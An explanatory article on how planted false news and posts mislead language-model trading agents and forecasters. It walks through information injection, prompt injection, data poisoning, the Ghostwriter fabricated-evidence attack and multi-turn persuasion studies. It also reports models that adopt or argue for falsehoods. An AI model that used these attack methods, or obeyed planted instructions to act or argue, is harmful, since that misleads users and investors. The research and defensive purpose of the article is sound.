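# Can AI analysts be misled by fabricated news and posts?

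## What an automated analyst reads, and how false text reaches it

An automated analyst is software, built on a language model, that reads outside text, such as news reports, company filings or social media posts, and returns a summary, judgement, forecast or decision. Anyone can publish some of that text, so a person can try to influence the system without breaking into it, by putting false text where the system will find it. Planted text is text that someone publishes or inserts for this purpose.

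False news moved markets before language models were used to read it. In 2013, a false post from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account briefly drove down US share prices. Software can now read such a post and trade on it before any person sees it.

### Systems in use

The plainest examples come from retail stockbroking. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers link outside AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account. An agent is a model that can operate other software, for example to look up a balance or place an order by itself. Customers are notified of every trade and are responsible for all of them, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. By late September Robinhood (2026) counted more than 150,000 such accounts, and it announced agents that run inside its own app. It is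 unclear how soon most customers will have them. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the roughly 29 million customers would get access "starting this week", while the company's announcement promised the agents "soon" to eligible US customers. One optional add-on, at $8 a month, tracks stories spreading on social media about thousands of stocks, so strangers' posts can reach an agent fairly directly. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, Roberts reports.

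Forecasting systems search the news and return probabilities. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, name two that they say run in production: the AIA Forecaster and a system from xAI built on its Grok model. Both rank near the top of ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores forecasts against what later happened. (The two researchers rebuilt both systems from published descriptions and gave them a fixed archive to search, so their results concern the designs more than the live products.)

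Government use is harder to see from outside. The CIA has produced its first intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), but the article concerns material gathered by spies and their tools, which someone publishing false text online has no obvious way to reach. A closer example is the US Defense Intelligence Agency, whose senior adviser for open-source intelligence (intelligence from public material) described using AI to sift "tens of millions" of pieces of data, according to *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026). His remarks do not make clear how much of that data is news or posts.

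### From a post to a trade

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests a trading agent with a false claim, such as a post saying that police have arrested the chief executive of a listed company. The attacker can only post text in public channels.

A false post can't mislead an AI analyst until a program collects it, and systems differ widely in what they collect. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a trading system that reads nine RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new articles) and company filings with the US securities regulator. A post on X would reach that system only if one of the nine feeds repeated it. By contrast, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran forecasters on an archive of 17.4 million articles from about 10,600 publishers, drawn from a public crawl of news sites.

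A short list of approved sources works as a defense at this step only if the system can verify who published each text. Lu and Zhang point out that in a crawled archive, the attacker can fill in the publisher's name. The check therefore needs provenance, which is checkable information about who published a text and when, such as a digital signature or an official filing number. A signature can show who published a text, but not whether the text is true. Genuine early reports of an arrest would also usually lack a signature, so an analyst that required one would miss real news.

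Once collected, the post is one of thousands of items, and a step called retrieval searches the collection or the web to select what the model will see. A common method turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Some systems also match words. Zhang and Stadie split their archives into passages of 220 words, which gave between 2,867 and 4,521 passages per archive, and their simplest forecasters read five of them. However persuasive a planted article is, it can affect those forecasters only if at least one of its passages is among the five.

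For this reason, Zhang and Stadie measure separately whether a false article is read and whether it is believed. In one set of runs, they give the model the false article directly. In the other, they add it to the archive and let the system search as usual. Wang and Saxena insert the false item straight into the news text that the agent receives, so it does not have to compete with other items for selection. Their results therefore describe what happens after a false post has reached the agent.

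Competition from genuine coverage might keep the arrest story out at this stage. A planted page faces little competition in a data void, a subject with few reliable pages. Checking for relevance doesn't help much, because a false article can still be relevant. Lu and Zhang's forecasters use a model to grade each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the planted articles averaged 5.8 against 3.4 for ordinary ones, as one would expect of text written with the question in mind.

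The system then places the surviving passages in the model's context, which is all the text the model can use when it produces an answer. For a trading agent, the context also holds the operator's instructions, recent prices and the agent's current position. The false story is one passage in five for Zhang and Stadie's simplest forecasters, and one in about 22 for a single agent inside the larger systems. Before the model answers, a filter can still remove the story, for instance by asking a second model whether each passage looks fabricated. The drawback of any such filter is its false-positive rate, the share of genuine items that it wrongly blocks or discounts.

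The model then judges the story by weighing it against the rest of its context and what it learned in training. That stored knowledge gives some protection against claims that contradict settled facts, but none against claims about this morning's events. Zhang and Stadie asked five models, with retrieval switched off, about 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them. Retrieval is meant to fill this gap, but the model still has no stored fact that would contradict a false report of a new event. It cannot settle the matter from the report's wording either. Corroboration could stop the arrest story at this stage. Several copies of one post would not be enough, but a system could look for a statement from the company or a second outlet with its own source, and withhold judgement until it finds either.

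A human reader decides what to do with a summary, but a trading agent returns an order. In Wang and Saxena's set-up, the order specifies an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Controls on the order work even if nobody has noticed the lie. *AllPath* (2026) describes a personal trading agent that holds every proposed trade in an approval queue before execution. The owner decides, rule by rule, whether the software only notifies, waits for approval or trades within set limits. Robinhood's new agents ask for approval of each trade by default, though the customer can switch that off, and they can spend only the money in their own account. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) recommends a stricter separation, in which the part of the system that picks trades cannot alter the limits and fixed rules check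 the price and size of every order.

Asking a customer to approve a trade protects against false news only to the extent that the customer checks the news first. If the customer sees "sell, chief executive arrested" and taps yes without checking whether the arrest happened, the approval step has provided no protection.

Published research designs include few of these safeguards. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that describes both a provenance check and a comparison across sources before the agent acts. Seven of the designs had released code, and none of it enforced a position limit outside the model. That code couldn't place real orders, so the finding applies to what builders might copy and isn't evidence about the systems brokers run.

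### Information injection and its neighbours

The arrest post is an example of information injection, in which an attacker plants text that contains false evidence but no instructions to the model. The security literature often discusses two other attacks alongside it, and these require different access.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Purpose of the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Information injection | A post or page that the system will collect | To supply false evidence for the model to weigh like any other news |
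| Prompt injection | Any text that enters the model's context, such as a user's message, a web page or the output of a software tool | To give the model instructions that its operator did not give |
| Training-data poisoning | Part of the data from which a developer trains the model | To alter stored knowledge or behaviour before the system reads any news |

The same web page could carry a false report of an arrest, which is information injection, or an instruction to ignore the model's rules and sell, which is prompt injection. An operator can reasonably forbid a model to follow instructions from web pages, and filters can look for text that resembles an instruction, but no operator can forbid a news analyst to use news as evidence. Wang and Saxena describe the agent's working rule as "treat news as evidence and act on it", and an agent that acts on a false report follows that rule without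 breaking any other.

The distinction between information and instructions is not always clear in practice. Wang and Saxena class five families of text as information injection, but one of them picks out a few market indicators and includes an instruction for the agent to decide on those alone.

Researchers also speak of poisoning a retrieval system, but the attacks they describe this way differ in how much access the attacker has. In many earlier ones, the attacker can either inspect the retriever and tune passages against it or write to a curated collection. The attackers in Lu and Zhang and in Zhang and Stadie can do neither. They publish articles without seeing any queries or getting feedback.

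### Measuring the effect

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which planted text changes the output. Write $d_0$ for the decision without the planted text and $d_r$ for the decision in run $r$ with it. Over $R$ runs the rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbb{1}[d_r\neq d_0],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. If 6 runs in 10 change, the rate is 60%.

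Percentages from different papers aren't directly comparable because researchers define success differently. Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares, so a planned purchase that becomes a "hold" is a success. Zhang and Stadie look only at forecasts that initially opposed the attacker and measure how many switched sides. If 60 out of 100 forecasts oppose the attacker and 45 of those switch, their measure gives 75%, although only 45% of all the forecasts changed sides.

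A belief score is the number a model gives on a fixed scale when asked how confident it is in a claim. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 ("strongly disbelieve") to 5 ("strongly believe"). In its illustration, the score for a false claim rises from 1 to 4 after the model receives fabricated evidence. The score may not match what the same system would do with money.

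The Brier score grades probability forecasts by the mean of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81.

The Brier score measures accuracy, so it can improve when an attacker moves a forecast that happens to shift towards the truth. Only 15% of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved "yes", and when they planted articles in favour of "no", one forecaster's score improved from 0.250 to 0.217.

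### Why a changed answer needs a baseline

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on two runs. When Lu and Zhang ran one forecaster twice with no attack, 12% of its forecasts crossed 50% between runs. In Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, a plain re-run reversed 17% of the forecasts that had gone against the attacker's intended direction, partly because many of those forecasts were close to zero.

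Reversal rates can badly mislead if we ignore how often a system found the planted article. Zhang and Stadie let two systems do their own searching on 60 stock questions, and each reversed 33% of the forecasts that opposed the planted article. The system that searched once found the article in only 17% of runs, so most of its reversals were noise. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster found it in 88% of runs, and the article caused most of its reversals.

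New evidence should change a forecast, so the ordinary effect of reading an article has to be subtracted as well as chance. Lu and Zhang measure the effect of adding any text with placebo articles, which are neutral pieces on the same topic. Five placebo articles moved 30% of one forecaster's eligible forecasts from "no" to "yes". Five planted articles moved 74%, a difference of 44 percentage points attributable to the false content. Zhang and Stadie make a similar comparison with real news. A genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions, while a fabricated one in the same position changed 64%.

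Wang and Saxena's agent was much steadier. Its decision never changed in 150 reruns without planted text. But those runs added no text of any kind, so, as Wang and Saxena acknowledge, the check rules out chance but not the effect of an extra block of text. To address this, they rely on another test that keeps the block and changes only its wording.

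## What theory says a reader can infer from text alone

An analyst is useful only if news can change its mind. A sensible reader who sees a report that police have arrested a company's chief executive becomes more confident that the arrest happened, and will sometimes do so even when the report is false. So an automated analyst that becomes more confident in a fabricated story hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Whether it has depends on how much the story should have changed its beliefs.

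### One report

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Write $\pi$ for the probability of the event before any report, $t$ for the chance that a report appears if the event happened, and $f$ for the chance that one appears if it did not. A reader who sees the report should then believe in the event with probability

$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{report})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

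In an invented example, there is a 0.1% chance that police arrested a certain chief executive last night. If they did, there is a 90% chance that a report appears, and if they did not, there is a 0.01% chance that somebody fabricates one. Over a million such nights, police would make 1,000 arrests, 900 of which would be reported. The other 999,000 nights would produce about 100 fabricated reports. About 900 of every 1,000 reports would therefore be true, so a reader who sees one should be about 90% confident that the arrest happened.

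If the fabrication rate rises to 1%, there are still 900 true reports but about 9,990 false ones, so the share that are true falls to about 8%. The report could have the same wording in both cases.

In the first case, even a perfect reasoner would believe all 100 fakes. An experimenter who showed it only fakes could record an attack success rate of 100%, although it would be right nine times in ten in ordinary use. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a reader reasons badly, at least when its usual sources are mostly honest.

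An 8% chance of an arrest can still justify acting, since it is about eighty times the starting figure. If an arrest would cut the share price by 20%, the expected loss is about 1.7%, and a cautious investor might reasonably sell some shares. Wang and Saxena suggest designing trading agents to reason this way, so that they respond to a dramatic claim from a doubtful source by reducing their position instead of completely reversing it.

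In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher John Earman shows that whether an event's rarity makes a report of it less believable depends on how false reports arise. Suppose a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that ticket 79 has won a lottery. If her mistakes fall evenly on all the wrong numbers, the announcement is 90% likely to be true however many tickets there are, because she would hardly ever name 79 by mistake. Now suppose a witness with the same error rate reports drawing a white ball from an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones. Every mistake about a black ball produces the same false report, "white", so the chance that the ball really was white is only 1 in 112.

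The lottery becomes more like the urn if the witness has bet on ticket 79, a complication Earman takes from the mathematician Laplace. If there were 1,000 tickets and all her false announcements named 79, the chance that 79 had won when she announced it would be under 1%.

An honest witness who misreports a winning lottery number could name any of the many wrong numbers. Accidental errors in the news are often scattered in the same way, across many possible companies and figures. Someone who plants a story chooses the company and the event, so the false reports are concentrated on the claims they can profit from. A source's record of honest mistakes can therefore make it seem much more trustworthy than it is on a claim that someone would gain by faking.

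### Two reports, or one report twice

A second report can restore most of the lost confidence. If the fabrication rate is still 1% and the two reports appear independently, the million nights include 810 arrests with two true reports and about 100 nights with two false ones, so the reader should be about 89% confident in the story. If the second report is a copy of the first, the figure stays at about 8%, because the copy would have appeared whether or not the original was true.

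Independence here has an exact meaning. Given that the event happened, the appearance of one report does not change the chance of the other, and the same holds given that the event did not happen. It doesn't mean that the reports are unrelated, since a real arrest would cause both. With $n$ independent reports, each with the same $t$ and $f$,

$$\frac{P(\text{event}\mid n\text{ reports})}{P(\text{no event}\mid n\text{ reports})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{t}{f}\right)^{n}.$$

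Earman concludes from this that enough witnesses would bring the reader close to certainty even if each would report the event more than half the time when nothing had happened, as long as each was somewhat more likely to report it when it had. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, the number of witnesses makes no difference, and if $f$ is larger, each extra witness makes the event less credible.

So many poor sources could in principle settle a question, but only if they were independent. An attacker with several accounts can easily break that condition. Suppose that whoever fabricates one report posts a second under another name half the time. Two reports then justify only about 14% belief. If the attacker always posts the second, the figure is 7.5%, slightly lower than for a single report, because a real arrest sometimes produces only one. This is why Wang and Saxena, whose attacker may post in several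 channels, argue that the force of corroboration comes from the sources' independence rather than their number.

Sources can also fail to be independent without coordinating. Ten newspapers that reprint one agency story amount to one report, and two reporters who rely on the same false press release are barely better evidence than one. An analyst should therefore ask how each outlet learned of the arrest.

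The absence of a report is also evidence. If one outlet reports the arrest and a second, independent outlet that would normally cover it does not, a reader's belief that the arrest happened falls from 8% to about 0.9%. But the second outlet needs time to find out, so its silence means very little in the first few minutes, when a trading agent has the most to gain from acting.

Experiments are needed to show whether language models discount copies in this way. Later sections describe tests with several false articles and with apparent agreement among posts.

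### What a filter can learn from the wording

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter can't reliably remove fakes before the model reads them if it sees only the text of one item. A fabricated post about an arrest and a genuine early report of the same event can have the same structure, vocabulary and level of detail, so the text doesn't establish whether the arrest happened. To the extent that the filter can't tell the two kinds of report apart, it can catch more fakes only by blocking more genuine reports at a similar rate.

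Probability theory limits how well any filter can separate fakes from genuine reports by their text alone. The share of fakes a filter catches, minus the share of genuine reports it wrongly blocks, can never exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a fake falls in the set and the probability that a genuine report does. If fakes and genuine reports follow the same distribution, the distance is 0 and the filter does no better than blocking items at random. If no text could be both, the distance is 1 and a perfect filter is possible.

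Accuracy alone can hide this problem. At a 1% fabrication rate, about eleven in twelve of the arrest reports in the example are false, so a filter that blocked every arrest report would be right about 92% of the time. It would also have a false-positive rate of 100%, blocking every true one too. Wang and Saxena therefore want researchers to compare defences at a fixed false-positive rate on realistic news.

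Wang and Saxena present the overlap between fakes and real news as an empirical claim, but their evidence is indirect. When they removed the named source or the urgent wording from a fake arrest report, it stopped changing their agent's decision, and genuine breaking news contains the same cues. That experiment shows which words affected the agent, but measuring the overlap would require training a filter to separate a collection of fakes from a collection of genuine reports. In their conclusion, they drop their earlier qualification and write that no content-only filter can separate the two, but their argument supports only the qualified claim.

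Under the weaker version, filters can still be useful, because many fakes may be badly made, with a wrong job title or a phrase that the supposed publisher never uses. Suppose a filter catches 80% of fakes and wrongly blocks 5% of genuine reports. At the 1% fabrication rate, a reader should give a report that passes the filter about a 30% chance of being true, instead of 8%. This improvement lasts only until attackers learn which features give their fakes away, since they can rewrite a fake as often as necessary.

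Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the argument also doesn't apply to a filter that can use information from outside the item. Such a filter could search for independent reports. It could compare a claim with data that the agent already holds, which would expose a false table of market indicators but not a fabricated report of an arrest. It could also check the publisher. In the example, the two fabrication rates might belong to two channels, one open to anybody and one restricted to verified companies. A reader should then give the same sentence an 8% probability of being true in the first channel and 90% in the second.

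The share price is riskier to check. Prices fell within minutes of the false Associated Press post in 2013, so a program that checked the post against the market would have found apparent confirmation.

### Cheap talk

The fabrication rate, treated so far as fixed, depends in practice on what people gain by lying. Economists study this under the name "cheap talk", which Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) defines as messages that are costless, non-binding and impossible to verify.

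Their example is a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when she is able enough to do it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able, because she would make it either way.

Someone who has bet on a fall in a share price is in the second position, since they want readers to believe in the arrest whether or not it took place. When the interests of the two sides are completely opposed, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes, every equilibrium leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if the sender had talked at random. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone.)

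Most news sources are somewhere between these cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a sender whose interests partly conflict with the reader's can still convey rough information. Suppose a company's prospects lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and its spokesman wants investors to think they are 0.1 better than they are. Investors can't trust an exact figure from him, because he would inflate it. They can believe him if he says only "weak", meaning below 0.3, or "strong", meaning above it. If the true value is 0.2, he would like investors to guess 0.3. "Weak" leads them to guess 0.15 and "strong" leads them to guess 0.65, so he prefers to say "weak". Under the standard assumption that each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual guess and the one it wants, he can't credibly be more precise than this, and if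 he wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, nothing he said would be credible.

A news feed mixes all these kinds of sender. Farrell and Rabin write that people ordinarily start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. An analyst reading an anonymous post often can't tell why, and so has to rely on the overall rate of fabrication.

The rate of fabrication should depend on how readers behave. In the arrest example, the probability that a single report is true drops below 50% once fabrications appear on more than about 0.09% of the nights without an arrest. Readers who know the rate and sell only when that probability is above 50% would stop selling, so liars would no longer profit. Honest reports would also lose their effect. A program that sells on every such report, whatever the rate, removes this limit on lying.

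The theory applies most fully to disposable accounts. Wang and Saxena put the cost of generating a fake post at less than one cent. A newspaper, by contrast, has a reputation to lose, and a company director who signs a false filing may face prosecution. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. The more an author stands to lose by lying, the more a reader can learn from the statement.

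### What has to be measured

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging an automated analyst, but it doesn't predict how a particular language model will behave. Experimenters have to test that by varying the evidence and observing the response. A model that changes its estimate as much after two copies of one report as after two independent reports has made a mistake, whatever the fabrication rate. Believing one well-made fake, however, may not be a mistake. Trials of filters are also needed to establish how far fakes differ from genuine news in style.

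The rates themselves are harder to estimate because they vary with the outlet, the subject and the hour. An outlet with an excellent record on company earnings may be careless about arrests. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* similarly objects to formulas that give each witness a single reliability score, because they leave out relevant details of the occasion on which the witness spoke. A reader can't work out the rates from incentives either. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

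## Experiments on belief: models given fabricated evidence

A language model that reads a news report can draw on both the report and what it learned in training, and early experiments tested what happens when the two conflict. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models often accepted a coherent passage that contradicted their stored knowledge. When the models also saw a passage that agreed with that knowledge, they tended to favor it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered facts in retrieved passages. Models adopted an altered answer less often when it was far from the truth, or when they had been confident of the right answer beforehand. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models conflicting web pages. A page's relevance to the question had the most influence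 on the models' answers, while scientific references and a neutral tone had little effect.

Rongwu Xu and colleagues (2024) instead argued with models over several turns, using repetition and appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), who rebuilt the experiment in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, report that some models ended up asserting that the Earth is flat.

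Later researchers have made the false evidence harder to refute by revising it repeatedly before testing models on it. They also record both whether a model's answer changes and how much its confidence shifts.

### MisBelief

Wan and colleagues built a test set called MisBelief to go with their 1-to-5 belief score. They took 1,600 news articles on eight subjects, including health, sport, politics and business, and had GPT-4.1 write three false claims from each, 4,800 in all. An "easy" claim contains errors that an average reader would quickly notice. A "medium" claim mixes accurate and inaccurate details. A "hard" claim stays close to the article but distorts or leaves out something important.

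GPT-4.1 also wrote three pieces of evidence for each claim, then criticised and rewrote them over several rounds. One claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and internet across Latin America. The first piece of evidence began as a remark from someone surprised to hear this, and after three rounds it had become a report that a named national broadcaster had interviewed astronomers about the danger. Across all the evidence, the share naming one of five well-known news outlets rose from 0.8% to 26.5%.

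Wan and colleagues then asked each model how strongly it believed each claim, once without evidence and once with it. These are the average scores for evidence that had gone through three rounds:

| Model | Easy claims, no evidence | Easy claims, with evidence | Hard claims, no evidence | Hard claims, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 | 2.86 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.42 | 3.13 | 2.39 | 4.07 |
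| Llama3-8B | 1.19 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.67 | 3.18 | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 1.28 | 3.00 | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 1.38 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 3.36 |

On average, over all the models and all three levels, scores rose by about 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 93%. The percentage is a bit misleading, because a one-point rise counts as 100% from a score of 1 but only 25% from a score of 4. Percentages also make GPT-5 look more gullible than GPT-3.5-turbo (a rise of about 120% against 90%), although GPT-5 gave false claims the lower score at every level, with and without evidence.

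A score above 3 means that a model leaned towards believing a claim. Without fabricated evidence, GPT-5 gave such scores to 0.4% of easy claims and about 5% of hard ones. With it, those figures rose to 37% and 74%.

Text that supported a claim didn't always make the models more confident in it. The first drafts, which were short comments hinting that the claim was true, lowered GPT-5's average on hard claims from 1.94 to 1.72. A single round of rewriting raised the average to 3.57. The models seem to have discounted such comments and responded to text that resembled reporting. One revised piece of evidence was enough to raise GPT-5's scores by 85%.

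Wan and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced the claims GPT-4.1 had made up with 250 false claims from 16 existing collections, which include Twitter rumours and COVID conspiracy theories. GPT-5's average rose from 1.65 to 3.02.

### Reasoning, size and advice

Qwen-turbo appears twice in the table because Wan and colleagues ran it both with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning made the model slightly more sceptical when it was given no evidence, but made the scores 23% higher when it was given fabricated evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model focuses on whether the evidence is consistent and does not check it against its existing knowledge.

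They may be right, but the experiment can't rule out another explanation, that reasoning helps a model take account of any evidence, true or false. Running the same comparison on true claims with genuine reports would help decide between the two. The result also comes from only one model, so it is weak evidence that reasoning models in general are easier to deceive.

Their claim that larger models can be more susceptible is weaker still. Qwen2.5-72B gave false claims higher scores than the smaller Qwen2.5-32B after reading the evidence, but it also did so before reading any. On hard claims, the evidence shifted the larger model's scores by 1.3 points and the smaller model's by 1.8.

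To see whether belief affects behaviour, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B for advice on 800 everyday questions related to the false claims. The evidence changed GPT-5's advice on 29% of them and Qwen2.5-72B's on 37.6%. They counted a change whenever GPT-5, acting as judge, rated a pair of answers 3 or lower out of 5 for similarity. Their introduction describes the 29% as cases in which risky advice replaced cautious advice. Some changes did make the advice riskier, but the percentage doesn't measure how many because it includes changes of any kind.

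The choice of questions matters even more, because all 800 came from claims that GPT-5 had correctly rejected at first and then accepted after reading the evidence. The 29% rate of changed advice therefore covers only attacks that had already worked on GPT-5, and the rate over all false claims would presumably be lower. Even in this group, GPT-5 gave much the same advice about 70% of the time, even though the prompt included the model's own explanation of its belief score, which one would expect to make the advice match the belief.

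### Was the higher score a mistake?

The models couldn't look anything up, and each prompt contained only the claim and the evidence, not the original article. In the eclipse example, a search might have shown whether the broadcaster ever aired such interviews. GPT-4.1, acting as critic, wrote that it could not verify the interviews without access to the broadcast. Wan and colleagues call their evidence hard to falsify, which is true for a reader who has only the text.

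The wording of the prompt may also have widened the gap between the two conditions. It asked whether the model believed the claim "based on the provided evidence". The runs without evidence used the same wording but left the evidence section empty. A model could reasonably have given a low score there because it had no evidence, and it might have done the same for a true claim. In the runs with evidence, a model that ignored the evidence would have failed to follow the prompt.

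People might not have done better. Two misinformation specialists, who were told not to use search engines, read 200 pieces of the evidence and judged 89.5% of them credible. That threshold was generous, because any score of 3 or more out of 5 counted as credible, and a 3 allowed for missing details and some uncertainty. The comparison with the models is also inexact, since the specialists rated the evidence and the models rated the claim. Still, the specialists' average score of 3.79 suggests that a careful person with only the text would often have found it believable.

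Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strongly GPT-5 reacted. If a score of 1 means a probability of zero, a score of 5 means certainty, and the steps between are even, GPT-5's average on hard claims rose from about 24% to 73%. Bayes' rule would produce that rise if the evidence was about nine times as likely to appear when the claim was true as when it was false. In the earlier example of the arrested chief executive, one report was 90 times as likely to appear after a real arrest, even at the higher rate of fabrication. By that comparison, GPT-5 was fairly cautious about three specific reports, especially as it had no warning in the prompt that they might be fabricated.

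The easy claims are harder to excuse. There the same conversion takes GPT-5 from about 5% to 47%, which implies a factor of about 17. It is odd to give evidence more weight when it supports a claim that one had good reason to reject. (I would not lean hard on the exact factor: near the bottom of the scale, a small change in the score makes a large difference to it.)

The experiment does not include true claims supported by genuine reports. If genuine reports raised the scores as much as fake ones, the models would be using evidence sensibly and failing only to recognise fakes, which may be impossible from the text alone. It would be a real fault in the models if fakes raised the scores more.

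With fabricated evidence, GPT-5's average belief score on hard claims was 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sport. Wan and colleagues attribute the lower health score to stricter safety training on health. Stored knowledge also seems to have given some protection, because it covers general medicine but not recent matches.

Looking things up would also do less against an attacker who uses only true statements, because checking each one would turn up nothing false. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a test of 14 models on rumours assembled from individually accurate posts. No single post established the rumour, but proprietary models accepted it 74.4% of the time on average and open-weight models (those that anyone can download) 70.3%. In an example about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, some posts placed a man named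 Ahmed Merabet near the beginning of the attack, and later posts reported his death. The models inferred a connection that the posts had not established.

### Ghostwriter: evidence with an instruction attached

*Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Ghostwriter, which uses one model to support a false or prejudiced statement with invented studies and statistics. It then places the result in another model's context, along with an instruction to argue for the statement whenever a user's question is relevant. That instruction makes Ghostwriter partly a prompt injection, so its success rates don't measure the effect of false evidence alone.

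The main test used 729 statements: 301 stereotypes and 428 falsehoods about brands, medicine, politics and personal wellbeing. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response supported the statement, from 1 to 10, and its scores closely matched those of 20 human raters on a small sample. When the question was directly about a medical falsehood, GPT-4o's own responses averaged 2.6 without the attack and 9.0 with the stronger version of it. For political falsehoods, the averages were 1.5 and 8.2. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 gave similar results.

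Newer models did only a little better. On a sample of 33 statements, 27 of GPT-5.4's responses and 28 of Claude-4.7-Opus's scored 8 or more. Nearly all the resistance came from a separate classifier that screens prompts to both models and can block dangerous ones. When the classifier let a prompt through, the models still produced arguments for the statement.

Yang and colleagues also kept the instruction but replaced their elaborate evidence with the short supporting sentence used in an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG. The average score for political falsehoods fell from 8.0 to 3.1, so the instruction wasn't enough by itself. For falsehoods about brands, which models are less likely to reject, it fell only from 9.0 to 8.2. The elaborate evidence without the full instruction was also weaker than the full attack, but they show that result only as a graph.

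The two attacks also produced different kinds of answers. Under Ghostwriter, 65% of sampled responses added new arguments for the false view, and only 5% attributed it to an outside source. With the PoisonedRAG text, none added arguments and 70% named a source. A reader of an analyst's summary can follow up a claim that comes with a source, but may not notice a claim that the analyst presents as its own conclusion.

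The scores are doubtful measures of belief. A model that follows an order to defend a position will produce text supporting it, whatever the model would say if asked for its own assessment. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 100 of GPT-4o's responses to the attack, it flagged 93% as unsafe, even though it usually produced such responses itself when attacked.

Yang and colleagues also tried 20 of their most effective statements on nine platforms. All 20 worked on eight of them, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Claude Desktop, and 11 worked on Character.AI. For these tests, they wrote the chatbot's hidden instructions, controlled a tool connected to it, or altered the user's message before it reached the chatbot. Someone who can only publish a web page could not do any of these things.

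### Arguing over several turns

An analyst may also meet a false claim as a series of messages, for instance in a discussion thread. Huang and colleagues tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether certain posts were hateful. GPT-4o wrote up to four rounds of argument for the wrong answer. The main measure, robustness, is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model began with the right answer and had switched to the wrong one by the fourth round. (A question that the model got wrong from the start therefore counts in its favour.)

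GPT-4o-mini had a robustness of 84% on general facts and 43% on medical questions. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, scored 4% and 1.5%, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen 2.5-7B averaged 49% across the three subjects, while Qwen 2.5-72B averaged 32.5%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no frontier models, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current systems.

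The medical result seems to conflict with MisBelief, in which models were harder to convince of health claims than of sports claims. But MisBelief's health claims came from general news, whereas Huang and colleagues took theirs from questions about medical research papers, a subject on which models may have less stored knowledge.

Changing the presentation had different effects on different models. Adding statistics to the arguments lowered GPT-4o-mini's robustness on medical questions from 43% to 28%, but raised Llama 3.2-3B's from 1.5% to 10%. Attributing the message to an authority raised Mistral 7B's robustness on general facts from 9% to 27%. Results about a credibility cue in one model, such as those from the trading experiments, may therefore not hold for other models.

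Asking a model to state its confidence reduced its robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Huang and colleagues had expected it to help the model keep its answer, as it seems to do with people. When an answer changed, the stated confidence had usually been falling for several turns, so it could serve as a warning sign if asking for it did not so often reduce robustness.

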